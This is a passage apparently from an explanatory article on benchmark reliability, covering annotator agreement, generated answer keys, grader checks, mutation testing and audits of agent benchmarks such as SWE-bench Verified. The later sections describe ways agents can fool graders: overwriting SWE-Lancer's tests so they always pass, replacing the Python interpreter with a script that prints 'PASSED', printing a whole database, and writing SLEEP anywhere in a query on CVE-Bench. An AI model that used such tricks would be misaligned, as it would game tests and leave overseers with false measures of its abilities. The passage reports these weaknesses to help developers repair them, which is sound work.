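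The same thing happens with unordered labels. In a hypothetical example of Artstein's, two annotators look for offers among 100 questions and 100 statements. "Would you like some tea?" could be an offer or a request for information, and "You need milk in your tea" could be an offer or an assertion. The annotators agree on 80% of the questions and 84% of the statements, but most of that agreement is due to chance, so alpha is only 0.058 for the questions and 0.187 for the statements. For all 200 sentences together, observed agreement is 82%, but chance agreement falls from about 80% to 40% because there are now two common labels instead of one. Alpha rises to 0.698 because the annotators can tell questions from statements. They still can't reliably identify offers, since they agreed on only five of the 41 sentences that at least one of them marked as offers.

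A benchmark that combines several sources or difficulty levels can have the same problem. Artstein recommends reporting agreement for each homogeneous part as well as for the whole. Agreement can vary widely between parts even when the overall figure is mediocre. In a study of head nods on video, alpha was 0.60 overall but ranged from −0.16 to 0.99 in individual clips.

### When people can reasonably disagree

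The standard argument for agreement assumes that each item has one correct label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this is often untrue of language. People will agree on whether "learn" is a verb, but they may reasonably differ on whether a comment is toxic, or on whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no in reply to "Everything ok?" Plank calls such plausible differences "human label variation" and separates them from errors, such as lapses of attention. One earlier study that Plank cites found such variation in at least 20% of its data.

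On this view, a majority vote throws information away. Plank wants researchers to publish every annotator's labels and to test models against the whole distribution of labels. Suppose 60% of annotators call a comment toxic. One model gives "toxic" a probability of 60% and another gives it 99%. Both get full credit if the answer key has only the label "toxic". Cross-entropy penalizes a model for giving low probability to labels that people chose, so lower is better. It is 0.67 for the first model and 1.85 for the second.

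This treatment does not suit all disagreement. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotators. These can look alike in the finished labels but need different remedies. Artstein describes a case involving identity, in which annotators with medical training read phrases in medical records, such as "possible early pneumonia", as expressing a greater likelihood than other annotators did. Doctors write these records for other doctors, so the medical reading is probably closer to what the writer meant, and a majority vote among laypeople would probably give the wrong answer.

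Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, by contrast, would keep hard items out of test data because nobody can yet determine the correct label, and comparing models on such items would be unfair. Researchers could still study these items and add them later, once a better theory settles the answer. This argument is strong for benchmarks that store a single answer per item, since a model can't be right or wrong about a question that has two defensible answers. However, the benchmark then covers only the clear cases, and its developers should say so.

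That drawback can affect the most useful items. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) examined benchmarks in which a system must find an image, given another picture and a written change to it. Nine annotators judged whether each of 50 queries was valid, and they disagreed mostly on borderline cases. The paper concludes that some of the queries worth keeping, those that systems can't solve by a shortcut, are inherently ambiguous and need careful filtering.

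Settling disputes by discussion does not avoid the problem. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automatic ways of grading agents with human labels on three aspects of the agents' behaviour. On one aspect, the two annotators at first agreed on only 65% of cases. Excluding every label they had settled afterwards changed the ranking of the grading methods on that aspect, but not on the other two or overall. The author therefore gives no definite ranking for that aspect.

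Asking the same annotators to label the same items again can help show why they disagree. If they differ because they hold different but settled opinions, each should give the same label the second time. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 50 items for each of four tasks, including detecting offensive language and judging whether one sentence follows from another, then repeat the work two weeks later. On average, the annotators agreed with one another on 66.7% of items and with their own earlier labels on 74.2%. Similarly, in Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's work on metaphor, annotators withdrew some of their own labels after four to eight weeks.

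These people were only slightly more consistent with themselves than with others, so fixed differences of opinion can't explain most of the disagreement. However, the researchers deliberately chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and agreement on ordinary items would probably be higher. They also hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to tell subjective items from ambiguous ones, but this failed. Two trained researchers could hardly agree on which items were which, and their labels did not account for the agreement rates. A search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing found only 56 that reported annotators' agreement with themselves.

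### Agreement is not a ceiling on scores

A model can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other, although researchers often treat that rate as the maximum. For example, if two annotators are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items and make independent mistakes, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. A perfect model would agree with each annotator on 80%. The annotators agree less with each other because a mistake by either one can cause a disagreement.

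Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform. Two artificial annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on one measured feature. Each labelled half of a training set of 1,000 items, and both labelled a test set of 100. A simple statistical model trained on their combined labels had a kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators, who had a kappa of 0.16 with each other. On the F1 score, which combines the share of positive items found with the share of positive answers that are right, the model reached 0.67 and the annotators 0.58.

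The model did better because it learned the annotators' common tendency and applied it without their random variation. Giving the two annotators different thresholds for a positive label increased the model's advantage, because it learned a compromise between them. The advantage shrank, and in some settings disappeared, when the annotators also used a second feature that the model was not given. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems with scores above human agreement.

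The mistaken belief has consequences for benchmarks. The 2015 paper introducing SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, justified collecting new human ratings partly by saying that models had already reached the agreement ceiling on older tests. Richie and colleagues reply that the older tests might still have been useful. The accuracy of the answer key limits a perfect model's score, but an imperfect model can exceed that limit by learning the annotators' shared mistakes, as Reidsma and Carletta's network did. A score above human agreement therefore doesn't prove that a model is better than people or that the benchmark is faulty.

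### When there are no annotators to compare

For some benchmarks, developers cannot get a useful agreement figure. The items may require experts, who are expensive and may be hard to find outside the developers' own circle. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the second annotator worked for the same organization as the author, who acknowledges that an outsider would have been more independent. Harvey and colleagues add that agreement may not be meaningful when annotators state preferences or write new material. Two good captions for the same video, for example, may share few words.

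Other items are too long to annotate reliably. Suppose an item in the network benchmark described 2,000 links, and an annotator handled each one correctly 99.9% of the time. The probability of completing the whole item without a mistake would be 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. If two annotators gave different answers, the likely cause would be fatigue, and their disagreement would be little evidence of whether the stored answer was correct.

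Developers compute such keys with code because a program can follow all 2,000 links in a fraction of a second. Artstein describes linguistic annotation as work for tasks that "cannot be performed mechanically". Tasks in programmatically generated benchmarks can be performed mechanically, so the lack of an agreement figure is not in itself a gap in their evidence. But developers still have no support for the key's correctness until they provide other evidence.

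Running the answer program twice and comparing the results does not show whether its answers are correct. Suppose a bug lets messages travel both ways along one-way links. In the earlier example, A can send to C, C to D, D to B, and B to E. For the question of whether a message can travel from E to A, the program outputs "yes", although the correct answer is "no". A second run gives "yes" again. Across 10,000 such items, the two runs match every time, and kappa is 1 as long as the key contains both answers, just as it would be without the bug.

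If a human annotator is right 90% of the time, the odds that a given label is right are 9 to 1. With two possible labels, a second annotator who is equally accurate and works independently will match a right label 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. A match is nine times as likely if the label is right, so it raises the odds to 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%. A second run of a deterministic program always matches the first, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the match leaves the odds unchanged.

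Annotators who share a mistaken rule lie between these two cases. The more their mistakes coincide, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the labels are correct. Running the same program twice is the extreme case, because all the mistakes coincide, even if two researchers run it on separate computers. One person who labels the items twice provides a little more information, since people can change their minds or notice an error.

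Rerunning the answer program can reveal unintended randomness or a damaged file if the results differ. Checking that the answers are right requires a test that could fail when the program is wrong, such as a comparison with a separately written solver. Agreement between annotators can still help with the parts of the benchmark that people wrote. For instance, several readers could say whether "Can a message travel from A to B?" allows other people to pass the message on. The whole answer key depends on that reading, and the program can't test it.

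## How programs generate questions with their answers

A generator turns a few decisions by its developers into thousands of items. For *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark of quick decisions such as sorting customers' support requests, the developers wrote message templates and tagged each one with the facts that decide its label, such as whether the customer is blocked or has money at stake. The generator fills the slots in a template with random names, amounts and dates, then varies the greeting and adds a few typing errors. It computes the label from the tagged facts, using the rule stated in the question.

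bAbI, a set of question-answering tasks from the mid-2010s, is an early example of this approach. Its short stories came from a simulated world of people moving between rooms. Most generators follow one of four patterns, which differ in where the answer comes from.

### Sample a hidden state and compute the answer

The network benchmark works this way. Its hidden state is the graph, which the model sees only as sentences.

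The hidden state can also be a procedure. *AgentLTL* (2026) tests whether agents follow written instructions while doing arithmetic with software tools. Its generator inserts numbers, such as the target at which a loop must stop, into a procedure and writes the procedure out in English. It then simulates the procedure to get the expected answer and the correct sequence of tool calls. The same template, seed and difficulty level always produce the same item.

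In A2RBench, the hidden state is a rule. The model sees a few inputs with their outputs, has to work out the rule, and applies it to a new input. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A2RBench*, had language models write the rules as code:

1. An author model describes a reversible rule and its inverse in words. A judge model rejects descriptions with obvious flaws.
2. The author model writes two Python functions, a forward function *f* that applies the rule and an inverse function *g* that undoes it. It also chooses the inputs.
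3. Code runs *f* on every input. The outputs become the worked examples and the answer key.
4. Code checks that *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x* for every input, which means that the inverse recovers the original.
5. The judge model compares the code with the description and discards trivial puzzles.

One of these rules rearranges a list. If the list has 14 positions, numbered from 0, *f* moves the symbol at position *i* to position 3*i*, subtracting 14 as often as necessary to stay within the list. The symbol at position 2 moves to position 6, and the symbol at position 5 moves to position 1, because 15 − 14 = 1. Multiplying by 5 in the same way undoes the move, so the symbol at position 6 returns to position 2, because 6 × 5 = 30 and 30 − 28 = 2.

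Once a rule has passed, another model writes up to nine more sets of inputs for it, and the existing code produces the answers. This turned 72 rules into 703 puzzles. Ma and colleagues then made second versions of 351 puzzles using different symbols, bringing the total to 1,054 items.

The method works only for rules that lose no information. It can't be used for "keep the last digit", because 15 and 25 both become 5 and the original number can't be recovered from the 5. It also can't be used for the network benchmark, because thousands of different graphs have the answer "yes".

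### Choose the answer first

Some problems are much easier to build than to solve. A program can multiply 101 by 103 and ask for the prime factors of 10,403 without having to find them itself.

*Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) describes 50 generators, designed mainly for training language models. Several start from the answer. One removes an element from an ordered set and shuffles the rest, and the question is which element is missing. Another chooses whole numbers, such as *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, and writes equations that they satisfy, such as *x* + *y* = 8 and 2*x* − *y* = 1.

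Every clue must be true of the chosen answer, and the clues together must rule out all other answers. If the second equation were 2*x* + 2*y* = 16, the chosen values would still fit, but so would *x* = 2 and *y* = 6. The equation generator therefore runs algebra software on the finished system to check for other solutions. The software also identifies systems designed to have no solution or more than one.

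### Let a solver label the problem

A generator can also sample a problem without its answer and pass it to a solver, usually an established program, to find the answer. For questions about tables, Reasoning Core generates a random database query and runs it on database software to get the answer. This differs only in degree from computing the answer directly, since the graph search in the network benchmark is also a small solver.

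*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) uses a solver to test reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Suppose one rule is "if the lights are on, someone is home" and another is "if the car is gone, nobody is home". The lights are on and the car is gone. If neither rule takes priority, both conclusions are undecided. If the rule about the car takes priority, "nobody is home" is justified and "someone is home" is overruled. ArgGYM's problems combine many such premises, rules and priorities, mostly written in symbols instead of English.

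To make an ArgGYM item, the developers fix a task type, one of 15 levels of structure, two settings that control how priorities work, and a seed. The generator then builds a random candidate problem, and code rejects it if it doesn't require the kind of reasoning the task is meant to test. For questions about the status of claims, for example, at least one claim must be justified, one overruled and one undecided. PyArg, an existing program for formal argumentation, computes the status of every claim, and ArgGYM stores what the grader will need. The developers tried seeds until they had two accepted items for each combination of settings, which gave 1,440 items (12 tasks × 15 levels × 4 combinations of priority settings × 2).

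In half of the tasks, the model must change a problem, for instance by adding rules until a given claim is overruled. Many different changes might work, so the grader applies the model's changes and runs PyArg again to check whether the claims now have the required statuses, instead of comparing the response with a stored answer. The resulting conclusions must also be consistent, and the response may use at most twice as many changes as the shortest solution the generator found.

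### Turn an existing question into a template

Developers can also start from a published question and replace its numbers with variables. *RePro* (2026) examines the VarBench method, which extracts the variables from an existing problem, rewrites the problem around them and produces a program to solve it. In an example from *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a question in which Alice has *n* apples and gives away *k*, so the answer is *n* − *k*.

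The original question comes with a known answer, so developers can check that the program reproduces it. But one match is weak evidence that the program is correct, because a program that wrongly computed *k* + 1 would also give the original answer of 3.

### What "correct by construction" guarantees

Developers sometimes describe generated answers as correct by construction. The answer key is guaranteed to be right for the hidden state only if the answer program implements the intended rule.

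Let *s* be the hidden state, *P*(*s*) the program's answer, which is stored as the key, and *R*(*s*) the answer under the intended rule. If *P*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) for every state the generator can produce, then every key is correct for its hidden state, no matter how many items there are. Annotators can't guarantee this, because even a person who understands the rule perfectly can make a mistake.

However, the model being tested receives a rendering of *s* rather than *s* itself, so its response should be judged against what the rendering means. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the rendering conveys *s* accurately, whether the question has only one right answer, or whether the question makes sense for the sampled values. It also assumes that *P* matches *R*, which running *P* can't establish.

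The formal guarantee in A2RBench covers less than it may seem to. Ma and colleagues prove that a task has a unique solution if it passes the check that *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x*. If two inputs had the same output, *g* would have to turn that output back into both of them, which is impossible, so different inputs must have different outputs. This argument is valid for the inputs that the code tested, and the paper assumes that it also holds for the rest. The check catches many coding errors, including a real case in which the inverse function rotated a string incorrectly. But it does not show that *f* matches the rule described in words, which is why the judge model has to compare them. It also does not show that someone who sees only the examples could tell which rule produced them.

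### Where errors can still enter

Mistakes can enter through the answer program, the rendering, the assumption that the answer is unique, or the range of sampled parameters. Sileo and colleagues audited two earlier collections of generators and confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym and in nine of SynLogic's generators, all under default settings. They had built a rival collection and knew whose code they were examining, so the counts don't fairly rank the three collections. But the individual faults are specific enough for anyone to check in the code.

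The answer program can apply the wrong rule or too few rules. By convention, 2 ** 3 ** 2, where ** means "to the power of", equals 2⁹ = 512, because the right-hand power comes first. One SynLogic generator works from left to right, which would give 8² = 64. In another, the task is to find every hidden mine that a Minesweeper player can deduce, but the answer program applies only the simplest rule of deduction and can miss some.

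An answer-first generator chooses the answer and then writes clues to fit it, so the stored answer is reliable only if the clue-writing code is correct. SynLogic's futoshiki puzzles are number grids with "less than" and "greater than" signs between some cells. The generator fills in a valid grid, then picks each sign at random without checking the numbers on either side. Each sign has an even chance of being right, so with the default four signs, only 1 in 16 stored solutions should satisfy them all.

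A fault in turning the hidden state into text leaves the answer key correct for the hidden state but wrong for the text. Suppose the network benchmark's template for a one-way link from A to C reads "A and C are linked". In the earlier graph, messages can travel only from A to C to D to B to E. For the question "Can a message travel from E to A?", the answer program correctly searches the one-way links and stores "no". But the text gives the links no direction, so a careful reader would trace a path from E through B, D and C to A and answer "yes".

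*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports faults of this kind in Planetarium, which tests whether models can translate planning problems from English into a formal language. Two rendering bugs made the English text disagree with the stored translation in half of the "floor-tile" problems (3,086 of 6,172). The researchers had tested two Claude models on 100 of these problems, 58 of which turned out to be faulty. Neither model solved any of the 58, while one solved 22 of the remaining 42 and the other solved 40. With the text corrected, one model solved 90% of the 58 faulty problems and the other solved 84%.

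Rendering a problem as text can also omit facts needed to answer it. In another SynLogic generator, the text gives the size and material of some replacement objects, but not the colours and smells the program also assigns them. The program then generates questions about those missing properties, and the answer key contains the values it drew, although the correct answer is "unknown".

An item may have several right answers while the key holds only one. Suppose an item in the network benchmark were to find the shortest route from A to B, and messages could pass through either C or D. If the key held only "A, C, B", a grader that accepted only that answer would mark "A, D, B" wrong. Developers can discard such items, state a rule for breaking ties, or use a grader that accepts any valid answer, as ArgGYM does for its tasks that require changes. Sileo and colleagues list ten more SynLogic generators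 that do not establish that their puzzles have a single solution, but they do not count these as defects because a suitable grader could accept the alternatives.

Puzzles about finding a rule are especially prone to having more than one valid answer. Suppose the examples are [1, 2] → [2, 1] and [3, 4] → [4, 3], and the new input is [5, 6, 7]. Reversing the list gives [7, 6, 5], swapping the first two numbers gives [6, 5, 7], and moving the first number to the end gives [6, 7, 5]. All three rules fit the examples and are reversible, so each would pass A2RBench's check. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that several rules can explain the same examples and appeal to the simplest one. They also have the judge model assess whether the examples are sufficient, but its assessment doesn't prove that only one rule fits.

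Finally, the sampled values may make no sense together. If a template allows any numbers, Alice may have 3 apples and give away 5, and the program will store −2 as the answer. People can't give away more than they have, but the original question left that condition implicit. *RePro* lists violations of such conditions among VarBench's typical failures. VeRA's version of the apple problem prevents this violation by requiring *k* to be smaller than *n*.

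A suitable range is harder to specify when a problem has several conditions. In *Automated Benchmark Creation with Agent Interaction* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024), language models wrote code that sampled calendar problems, in which people with different free hours need to find a time to meet. Each person's schedule can be reasonable even though no slot suits everyone. Of the calendar problems, 93% had a solution. For a set of writing tasks with several requirements each, a language model judged only 73% to be feasible, partly because requirements about position and order contradicted each other. The developers removed the items that failed.

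### One fault, many items

An annotator's misreading of a line usually affects one item, but a fault in a generator's template or code recurs in every item that uses it. Generating more items doesn't reduce the share affected, because a faulty template that supplies about a quarter of 100 items will also supply about a quarter of 10,000.

The errors in the network benchmark are also systematic, because only "no" keys can be wrong. Dropping the direction of the links never makes a "yes" key wrong, since any route along one-way links is still a route when the links work both ways. If half of the keys are "no" and every pair of people is connected once direction is ignored, a model that reads the text perfectly will answer "yes" every time and score 50%, the same as guessing.

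Longer items are more likely to contain a faulty sentence. *StepGame* (2022), a benchmark modelled on bAbI, describes where objects stand in relation to one another. Crowd workers wrote sentences for some spatial relations, and the developers adapted them by hand for others. *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) later found that 14 of the 214 resulting templates (6.5%) stated the wrong relation. Items that need more steps of reasoning contain more sentences. If every template were equally likely, an item with ten sentences would have a 49% chance of including at least one faulty one (1 − 0.935¹⁰). The 2024 paper also found that the share of affected items in the actual data rose with the number of steps.

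The same mechanism makes faults easier to repair. Once someone has found a fault, they can repair every affected item by correcting one template or line of code and rerunning the generator, whereas an annotator's scattered mistakes have to be found one by one. Vaccarino and colleagues corrected all 3,086 faulty Planetarium problems and released the new version.

Correcting a template does not always fix items that are already in use. Four of StepGame's faulty templates could not be repaired in the existing data. For two of them, the generator had used the same sentence for several relations. One sentence that placed an object above and to the right of another was also used for "below and to the right" and "above and to the left". The wording alone does not show which relation was intended, so the audit removed such sentences. *CARGO* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, had a template that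 repeated a work-order number in 21 of its 30 items, or 7.1% of the whole release. It left the existing items unchanged and corrected the template only for future releases, because the labels were still right.

How much work a repair takes also depends on where the fault was. If only the answer program was wrong, the questions stay the same, and researchers can regrade the saved responses. If the rendering was wrong, they have to correct the text and run every model again. The network benchmark's developers could avoid rerunning the models by keeping "A and C are linked" and recomputing the key for two-way links. The key would then match the text, but the benchmark would no longer test whether models can follow the direction of a link.

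## Running the checks on right and wrong answers

Developers can find some of these faults by running a benchmark's grader on responses whose correct grade they already know. The grader should accept a right answer and reject a wrong one. Neither test needs an annotator, and developers can rerun both automatically whenever the benchmark changes.

### The executability check

An executability check runs an item's environment, reference solution and grader together. The environment has to build, the reference solution has to finish within its limits, and the grader has to accept the result. Zhu and colleagues include this idea in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of recommended practices for benchmarks that test AI agents. They advise developers to provide an automatic solver for each task, because a successful run helps show that the task's setup is correct.

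In *DATALOGBENCH*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the check to 136 tasks in which a model reads a question and writes a program in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from given ones by applying rules. They kept a task only if its reference program finished within 30 seconds and produced exactly the stored output on every example. All 136 released tasks meet both conditions.

A pass shows that the item has at least one solution that the grader accepts, and that the parts of the item work together. A failure can reveal a missing file, a wrong answer format or a fault outside the items. In *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the test runs on five software-repair tasks failed at first because of a bug in how the researchers' code called the official grader. After the researchers fixed the bug, the reference solution passed all five tasks and an empty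 submission failed all five.

An item that runs successfully once may later break. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, relied on live websites for its section on the Chrome browser. By the time of Zhu and colleagues' audit, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the section's 46 tasks, and the best open-source agent's score was 28 percentage points too low. Developers would notice such damage if they periodically reran a reference solution for every task.

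A program's agreement with its own expected output is weak evidence that the stored answer is right. Li and colleagues call this agreement "well-formedness" and warn that it is weaker than it looks. In a programmatically generated benchmark, the reference program often produced the expected output, so even a faulty program would match it.

Even a correct match may test very little of the program. The program might contain a rule that never affects the output, or compute a result for which the benchmark stores no expected value. Li and colleagues search for both problems automatically and find neither in the released tasks. But they point out that a task whose expected outputs were all empty would pass all these checks, even though a program that did nothing would solve it. Developers have to submit wrong answers to find such tasks.

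### Empty, constant and guessed responses

An empty answer is the easiest wrong answer to test. The do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because 38% of them are deliberately impossible, and the grader counts an impossible task as solved if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that understands the rules and refuses the request therefore gets the same result as one that does nothing. The GPT-4o agent, which attempted the tasks, scored 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks are impossible, so doing nothing scores much lower there.

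A program that always gives the same answer can also score well. If 70% of the answers in the network benchmark are "yes", always printing "yes" scores 70%, so a score of 72% is weak evidence that a model can solve the problems. Developers can limit the best constant answer to 50% by generating equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items. Random guessing also scores 50% on average, but on a test of 20 such items, about one guesser in 50 would get at least 15 right. Asking for the route itself would make guessing much harder.

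Another trivial strategy is to give every possible answer at once. A grader that searches a response for the word "yes" would accept "yes or no". Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, where the grader looked for text copied from the database. An agent could pass these tasks by printing the whole database.

Agents that can change files may also be able to change their own scores. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent could list and overwrite the files in the archive without the password, so it could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

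Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a similar weakness in a benchmark of software repairs. They wrote a scripted agent that edited none of the project's code and replaced the Python interpreter with a script that printed "PASSED". The original grader ran in the same environment, so it ran this script instead of Python and gave full marks. Dan and colleagues now copy the agent's changes to the code into a fresh environment and run the tests there.

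### An audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to assess ten well-known agent benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity (whether the tasks test the intended ability), and seven had faults in outcome validity (whether a passing grade means success). All ten had shortcomings in how their developers reported results.

These counts do not give a failure rate for benchmarks in general, because the researchers chose popular open-source benchmarks that covered a range of abilities. The faults also vary in severity. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the language-model judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose stored answer was "N/A". This and other grading faults raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

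KernelBench had a much larger error. Models write kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, and the benchmark grades them by fuzz testing. The grader runs the model's kernel and a correct one on randomly generated arrays of numbers and compares the results. It varied the numbers but always used the same array shapes and memory layouts, so a kernel that worked only for those could pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of kernels and found that the share counted as correct was 31 percentage points too high.

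Random inputs are useful only if a wrong program would give a different result on them than a correct one. For example, ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. If every random input is negative, the correct output is all zeros, so a program that always returns zero would pass every test.

The checklist also exposed faults in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and gets information from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, SLEEP. But the command could appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in a query. This raised measured performance by 32.5%. For another type of attack, agents succeeded suspiciously often in trial runs. The grader checked whether anything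 had contacted a forbidden server, and the agents could contact it directly without attacking the application. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

### Mutants and the mutation score

Empty and constant responses reveal only the most obvious flaws in a grader. To find subtler gaps, developers can use mutation analysis, a technique from software testing. They make many copies of a correct solution, each with one small deliberate fault, and run the tests on these mutants. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants that the tests catch.

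A Datalog program for the network benchmark needs only two rules:

1. X can reach Y if there is a link from X to Y.
2. X can reach Z if there is a link from X to some Y, and Y can reach Z.

Deleting rule 2 produces a mutant that recognizes only direct links. If every route in the test graphs has a single step, as in a graph with links from A to B and from C to D, the mutant gives the same answers as the correct program and survives. A model that ignores longer routes would get full marks. A graph with links from A to B and from B to C would catch the mutant, because the correct program finds that A can reach C and the mutant does not. Deleting rule 1 would leave a program that never finds any route, so any graph with a link would catch it.

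Li and colleagues mutated all 136 of their reference programs by deleting a rule, deleting one condition from a rule, or connecting a variable to the wrong column of data. Of the 1,948 resulting mutants, the Datalog system rejected 427. They ran the remaining 1,521 on the benchmark's evaluation variants, the sets of input facts and expected outputs used to score models. The benchmark has 251 variants, with one to seven for each task.

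| Mutants | Variants used | Caught | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,521 from the three original kinds of change | One per task | 1,246 | 81.9% |
| The same 1,521 | All 251 | 1,440 | 94.7% |
| 800 from five further kinds of change | All 251 | 693 | 86.6% |

The 115 extra variants caught 194 more mutants, so a single test input per task would have missed many plausible mistakes. Li and colleagues also let two coding agents revise their programs until the programs gave the right output on one example. In each run, the evaluation variants rejected 11% to 13% of the programs that had matched the example perfectly.

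The 94.7% is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues had chosen the variants partly for their ability to catch those three kinds of mutant. They therefore tried five other kinds of change, such as removing a "not" or swapping a minimum for a maximum, without adding any variants. The 86.6% score on these mutants is a fairer estimate of how well the tests would catch unfamiliar mistakes.

The tests were weakest on mutants with an altered comparison, catching only 77 of 124 (62%), compared with 616 of the other 676 (91%). Changing "less than 3" to "at most 3" matters only if the value 3 occurs in the data. If the network benchmark limited messages to a certain number of steps, its developers would need to test some routes of exactly that length.

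### What a mutation score leaves out

Some mutants survive because they aren't wrong. Suppose the network program had a third rule: X can reach Z if X can reach Y and Y can reach Z. The rule is true but unnecessary, since the other two rules already find every route. Deleting it creates an equivalent mutant, one that gives the same output as the original on every input. No test can catch such a mutant, but it still counts as a miss and lowers the score.

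Of the 1,521 mutants, 1,440 (94.7%) were caught, 70 survived, and 11 crashed or otherwise failed while running. An automatic check found that 13 of the survivors were equivalent to the original programs. Excluding them would raise the score to 1,440 / 1,508, or 95.5%. If all 70 were equivalent, the score would be 99.2%. Li and colleagues did not examine the other 57 individually, so they kept every survivor in the calculation and describe 94.7% as a lower bound.

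A mutation score also doesn't measure how likely the grader is to catch a wrong response from a model. The number of mutants of each kind depends on where the reference programs can be changed, while models may make quite different mistakes. To look for wrongly accepted programs directly, Li and colleagues generated 499 new inputs for 58 tasks that had only one evaluation variant at the time, and reran 3,434 programs that had passed. Of these, 116 failed on the new inputs.

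When the researchers inspected these rejections, they found that only six programs were wrong. In 65 cases, the question did not define what should happen on the new input, and in the other 45 it had two reasonable readings. The original tests had therefore accepted very few clearly wrong programs, although the new inputs may have missed some. The result also shows a risk of adding tests automatically. Most of the extra rejections came from unclear questions, so counting them all as failures would have penalized models unfairly.

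Mutation analysis assumes the reference program is correct. If that program treats one-way links as two-way, the tests can catch every mutant and still enforce the wrong rule.

Developers can also mutate the grader. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which graders they could trust before using the graders' verdicts as the correct answers in an experiment. They prepared several submissions for each task. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, these were the reference solution, an empty submission, and the reference solution with one of its added lines removed.

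Depending on the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also deleted a check from the grader and looked at whether any submission's verdict changed. If none did, the submissions had never tested that check. They ran the grader three times to see whether its verdicts stayed the same, and reviewed by hand every verdict that differed from the intended one. On SWE-bench Verified, 138 tasks with 435 submissions passed this process.

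### The tests of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench shows how much can go wrong in a benchmark that passes both basic checks by design. Each task gives a model a real bug report or request from an open-source Python project and requires it to write a patch (a set of code changes). The grader then runs the tests that the project's developers submitted with their own patch. Some of these tests fail on the original code and pass with the developers' patch, so an empty patch fails and the developers' patch passes. Other tests check that the model's patch hasn't broken anything else.

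According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI released 500 tasks that the developers considered free of serious problems. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated that only 5% to 10% of these were flawed, reasoning that the projects' maintainers had accepted every fix and the developers had then screened the tasks.

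Later audits found more faults, including tests that accepted wrong patches and tests that rejected correct ones. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests and repaired the code that reads test results. It identified 169 wrong patches that had counted as passes on SWE-bench Verified, and correcting those results changed 11 of the 45 leaderboard positions.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used mutants to look for further gaps. A language model first wrote new tests for the code affected by each reference patch. It then wrote mutants of the patch that passed the existing tests, and three language models voted on whether each mutant behaved differently from the original. If a wrong mutant passed, the system wrote a test to reject it. If a mutant that behaved correctly failed, the system relaxed the test responsible. Equivalent mutants complicate the calculation of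 a mutation score, but here they were useful as examples of right answers written differently.

In one task, a database tool has to pass a password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so twenty-five patches passed even though they did not convert the password to text. They failed a new test that used a password stored as a number.

Across the whole benchmark, the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

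A new test that is too strict can reject a correct patch. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks whose tests demanded details specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests before calculating their results. Leaving the 53 tasks out reduces the rejected share to 15.2%. Other researchers have reported lower figures. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. All of the studies found wrong patches that pass, but they used different systems and methods, so the true rate is uncertain.

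Other tests were too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One bug report asked for a diagram tool to recognize type labels in code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a working solution with a differently named function failed.
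- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. The developers of one mathematics library had fixed three problems with a single patch. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

An executability check can't detect either of the main faults, because the reference patch contains the expected function name and fixes all three problems. Finding these faults requires a correct solution from someone who hasn't seen the reference.

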